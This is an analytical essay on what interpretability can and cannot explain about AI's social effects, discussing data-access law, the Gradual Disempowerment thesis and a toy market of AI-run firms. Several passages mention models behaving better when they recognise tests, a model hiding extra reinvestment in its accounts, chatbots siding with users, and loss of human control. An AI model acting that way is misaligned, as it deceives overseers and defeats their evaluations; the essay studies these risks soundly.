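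Knowing a model's internals would barely help researchers account for ordinary interference, in which one person's use of AI affects another person's results, because the model doesn't contain information about who reviews whose code. It could help more with effects that appear only when everyone uses AI (s = 1), if those effects come partly from the models themselves. Researchers who knew how copies of a model respond to one another, or whether models from different companies share a flaw, could predict some of these effects before adoption became universal. They would still need separate information about how people behave.

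### A result about last year's model

The Meta experiment took place in 2020 and its results appeared in 2023. The larger experiment on X took just as long. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, observes that Instagram had by then moved to a much more algorithmic feed in response to TikTok, so the study described an earlier version of the platform and nobody could repeat it. Language models change faster. Three new ones came out during the last eight months of the study by He and colleagues, who tried to estimate a separate effect for each. When they tested the method on a month with no new model, they found an effect just as large. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that the effects they measured did track major launches.

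If researchers had to start again with every model, their findings would always come too late. They need a way to apply an old result to a new model, but extrapolating the old numbers isn't enough, for the reason given in the Lucas critique. Suppose a study finds that a chatbot takes the user's side in 30 percent of conversations about family quarrels, and that 10 percent of the users whose side it takes then break off contact with a relative. This means 3 percent of these conversations lead to a break. A new model takes the user's side in only 15 percent of tests. If nothing else has changed, 1.5 percent of conversations should now lead to one.

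This forecast combines an old measurement of people with a new measurement of a model, without looking inside the model. It may be quite good, but people might find the new model more convincing. If 20 percent of them acted on its support, the total would be back at 3 percent. Only a new study of users would reveal this change, because interpretability can't detect it.

The 15 percent forecast could also be wrong. The new model might take sides less often only when a conversation looks like a test, or it might start taking sides after two hours of conversation, when testers talk to it for only two minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognised tests, which researchers discovered from its internal activity. Looking inside the model helps here because it can show why the model behaves well. The forecast is well founded if that reason also applies outside the tests. But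 an engineer who could see that the model got the same score by recognising the tests would know the forecast was too low before any customer used the model.

The same goes for a result that seems to carry over to a new model, because two models that score alike in every test can still differ in a case nobody tested. A researcher who has only the test results has to hope that the old study's conditions cover the new model's quirks, but could check this with full internal interpretability.

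So far, this is only an argument about what would help. There seems to be no published case in which researchers started from a measured social effect of one model, compared that model's internals with its successor's, and correctly predicted how the effect would change. An experiment wouldn't be hard to set up. Before a trial of the new model, one team could forecast its effect on users from tests alone, and another from tests and internals. If the second team's forecasts were reliably better, the claim that internal knowledge adds nothing would be false. Until somebody tries this, relying on output tests alone is reasonable for common behaviour but risky for behaviour that is rare or hidden.

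### Who can get the data

Studying an AI system from outside depends on companies almost as much as studying its weights does. Meta ran the 2020 experiments with the researchers, Anthropic analysed its own users' conversations, and a software company let He and colleagues see its records on condition that they didn't name it. ADP removed the firms' identities from the payroll data it gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so they can't find out which of these firms adopted AI. That information is the most likely to settle the argument about remote work, and the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on it.

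Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can apply to a national regulator if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide data for research on systemic risks, such as risks to elections or public health. The platform can ask for a change to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger its security or confidential information. Under the same article, regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which complements the outside research on risks.

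The detailed rules for researchers' access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to apply, get the data and publish. Access to public data started earlier, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Article 40 also doesn't oblige a platform to run an experiment, and it doesn't cover payroll companies, employers, or an AI developer that has no designated service.

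Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that the organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This is less than an explanation of how the network computed its output, since the organisation can describe the system's role without knowing that.

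An explanation of one decision about one person is also far from a consequence-level explanation. A rejected job applicant might learn that an AI system gave her a low score and that the employer interviewed nobody with a score that low. She would not learn how many other applicants were rejected the same way, or that nine other employers were using the same supplier.

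## Whether the answer changes as AI systems do more of the work

In most of the cases so far, a person decides what to do with a model's output. A recruiter interviews an applicant or doesn't, and a reviewer approves some code or sends it back. These decisions are part of u and e in Y = F(m, u, e), which is why complete knowledge of m leaves so much of Y unexplained. If a second model decides whom to interview and a third approves the code, more of what determines Y happens inside models. With full internal interpretability, people could inspect all of that processing, which they can't do with a recruiter's reasoning.

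In the earlier formula for harm from false answers, interpretability supplies only q, the model's rate of false answers, as long as the users are people. If AI agents ask the questions and act on the answers, then a, the chance that somebody acts on a false answer, also becomes a fact about a model. The mix of questions, p, becomes partly a fact about a model, because it depends in part on how an agent words its questions. The rest of p still depends on what the agent's owner wants to find out.

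The argument in this general form is a reconstruction, but Caputo (2026) makes a version of it for government in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. US courts and Congress often can't follow the reasoning of expert agencies, so they mostly check that an agency followed the right procedure. The procedure has become so burdensome that an agency recently took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-quality standard. Caputo thinks advances in interpretability and related fields may eventually let overseers verify the substance of decisions in ways that are "impossible with human administrators". He calls this more speculative than his main proposals, which include a dossier on each AI system's purpose, evaluation and versions. An agency could compile that dossier without examining a network's internals.

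Much of what makes AI decision-makers easier to study than human ones doesn't depend on interpretability either. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that discrimination can be extremely hard to detect when people make the decisions, and that algorithms require much greater specificity. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of their actions, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, an auditor could send an AI recruiter the same CV 1,000 times under different names.

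Societies have also long relied on opaque systems other than AI. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that government bureaucracies are opaque, and that societies responded by recruiting specialists and building institutions to monitor and audit them.

It is hard to say how much consequential work AI already does. Caputo reports that the US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 inventory of AI in federal agencies lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 (about 12 percent) are "high-impact". But the inventory would count a program that sorts a few dozen letters the same as one that screens a million benefit claims, and the total doesn't show how often officials overrule either. The labour-market studies estimate which jobs AI could affect, not what share of decisions it makes.

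### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect AI to replace people in most roles, but they think this would remove the main reason societies serve people. A company sells coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay because other companies need their labour. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. The economy is therefore largely people producing things for other people, and it can respond to what they want without anyone intending it to.

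States have also depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have often had to educate them and give them rights to get their cooperation. Soldiers can refuse orders, and even a dictator has to worry about a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and can be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies that also used AI for administration and security might need its citizens even less.

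Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with the communities that held it. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas by themselves, that limit on harmful ideologies weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push all three systems in the same direction. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to repair one system can put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it just as it comes to depend less on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people may lose the ability to object. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement,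 the people in it get less practice at judging, until they no longer have the expertise to challenge an AI system's decision.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. The teams' work may displace work that people do on their own if it is cheaper or better in other ways, even if it reflects human values less well.

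The paper's most important claim here is that this drift can happen while every AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". An AI system that buys supplies for a factory may do exactly what the owner wants, and so may one that advises a finance ministry. The ministry could still come to draw less of its revenue from wages and more from AI profits. Neither system has to malfunction for this to happen, so an engineer who understood both completely would find nothing to repair.

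To detect the drift, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the most popular content is still created by people, and how common close relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces.

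A statistician could collect these social indicators without knowing how any model works. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well models can persuade people or influence their emotions, but these would examine a model's outputs. They do see a use for explanation, since one remedy they propose is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people.

People delegate work all the time, so a large AI share of GDP would not prove that they had lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the danger as permanently losing the ways to change objectives, rules and authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A more direct indicator of that permanent loss than GDP share might be how often people try to reverse an AI system's decision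 and succeed.

### A market run by copies of one model

Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario from Critch and Russell (2023) in which automated companies increasingly prefer to deal with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers, so it has no business reason to protect them.

A small invented market shows how much a complete understanding of the models would explain. Two companies, A and B, do all their buying and selling through copies of one model. Researchers understand this model completely. It obeys its owners, buys from the cheapest seller and sells to the highest bidder. Each company starts with capital of 100 and earns a profit of 20 percent a year. A's owners have told the model to pay out half the profit to people and reinvest the rest, while B's owners have told it to pay out a tenth. People have no other income, so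 their share of all spending is

(0.5 × K_A + 0.1 × K_B) / (K_A + K_B),

where K_A and K_B are the two companies' capital.

This share is 30 percent at first. But A grows by 10 percent a year and B by 18 percent, so after 20 years A has 673 and B has 2,739, and people's share has fallen to about 18 percent. Their yearly income has risen about tenfold, from 12 to 122. If the supply of electricity is fixed at 100 units a year, and people and companies spend the same fraction of their money on it, the amount people get falls from 30 units to 18, because the price has risen 17-fold and their income only tenfold.

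Kulveit and colleagues call the first change relative disempowerment, because people have more wealth but less influence over what the economy produces. The electricity example shows how this could turn into what they call absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for necessities.

Both copies of the model did what their owners asked. The outcome came from those instructions and from a kind of selection, because the company that pays out less grows faster. If a law made both companies pay out half their profits, after 20 years people would have an income of 135 and get 50 units of electricity. Total profit would be 269 instead of 682, which would give owners a strong reason to evade the law or move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to have this weakness, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting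 around it.

Anyone who knew the payout rates and the rate of return, neither of which is in the model's weights, could have forecast all this with simple arithmetic. But the forecast also assumes that the model follows its owners' instructions. If it reinvested more than they had asked and hid this in the accounts, people's share would fall faster, and someone who had studied the model's internals might be the first to find out.

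A real market would have many more companies, and a full account of every model in it would leave out who trades with whom, which models survive competition, who owns the proceeds and which rules apply. Records could supply much of this information. Trading agents can log every deal, records can show which models have lost customers so far, tax offices and company registers can show who receives the profits, and the current laws are public. With good enough records, researchers could trace how the models' known tendencies combined, including any spiral that arose from coupling.

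The rest depends on choices that nobody has made yet, so no amount of inspection can reveal it today. Legislators may change the payout rule or decide whether an AI system can own property, owners may sell or give away their shares, and developers may release a model that displaces the current ones. Researchers can still make conditional forecasts, for example that people will get 50 units of electricity if the payout law passes and companies obey it.

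If models eventually make these choices as well, a complete account of the models would cover much more of what determines Y. People might still have to run the whole system to find out what it would do, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs. They would also need accounts of models that nobody has trained yet. And even if people could explain more of Y by looking inside models, they might have less control over it, and could end up understanding the market very well but being unable to change it.

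### Why the drift might not be smooth

The invented market also leaves out how people respond when they notice their electricity bills. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh have the same gap. He argues they include only feedback that makes things worse, treat the public as onlookers, and assume AI spreads much the same way everywhere. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

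He proposes five groups of social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is how people interpret what happens. For example, customers' fears can bring down a sound bank, and whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it.

People who share such a belief may organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and unions have recently gone on strike over AI. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

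Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one railway gauge replace more than twenty others, and current choices about whether to release a model's weights could have similarly lasting effects. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's labour protections and China's control over companies could each lead to a different path from that of the United States, which is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". His last group is psychological. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

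Interpretability researchers look for different mechanisms from these. A complete account of a companion chatbot's computation might show how the chatbot encourages attachment, but not which users would campaign for or against it. The scenarios need more sociology if Jedlička is right about what they lack.

Jedlička's charge that the scenarios contain no opposing forces is a little too strong for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses attempts to protect people through the state or culture and explains why these might fail. But it contains little about organised resistance beyond the possibility that AI-assisted security forces could suppress it. Jedlička doesn't turn the mechanisms in his own alternative into a procedure for building scenarios, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

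There seems to be no published reply to his paper. The nearest thing is an earlier essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, whose author co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It describes a common response as a shell game. When listeners are told that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When they are told that the state may stop serving people, they answer that culture and democracy will prevent it, and if culture is in doubt, they may turn back to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these systems would be losing their need for people at the same time.

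The same reasoning applies to resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it gets weaker as AI becomes able to replace them. The outcome may therefore depend on when people act. This helps Jedlička's case, because his central idea, the "social singularity", is that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI arrives. People who act on that expectation still have jobs, so they can strike or withhold taxes. But nobody knows whether they would act early enough, or whether they would win.

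*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises another objection, which is that people own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, governments can tax them. In the invented market, B's owners could raise the payout whenever they liked. The notes therefore predict that power will be concentrated among a few people, which is bad enough, rather than lost by everyone. They estimate that universal disempowerment with technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

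The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that truthful AI assistants would warn leaders of their approaching loss of power, which the leaders could then agree to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* is more doubtful about help from future AI. It argues that companies and governments will build these systems after weaker AI has already changed what those institutions want.

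If the notes are right, a great deal depends on whether the assistants are truthful. That is a fact about models, and testing might not establish it if the assistants can recognise tests. People who rely on AI to tell them how their society is changing would therefore have a strong reason to study its internal workings, and a stronger one as they lost other ways of finding out.
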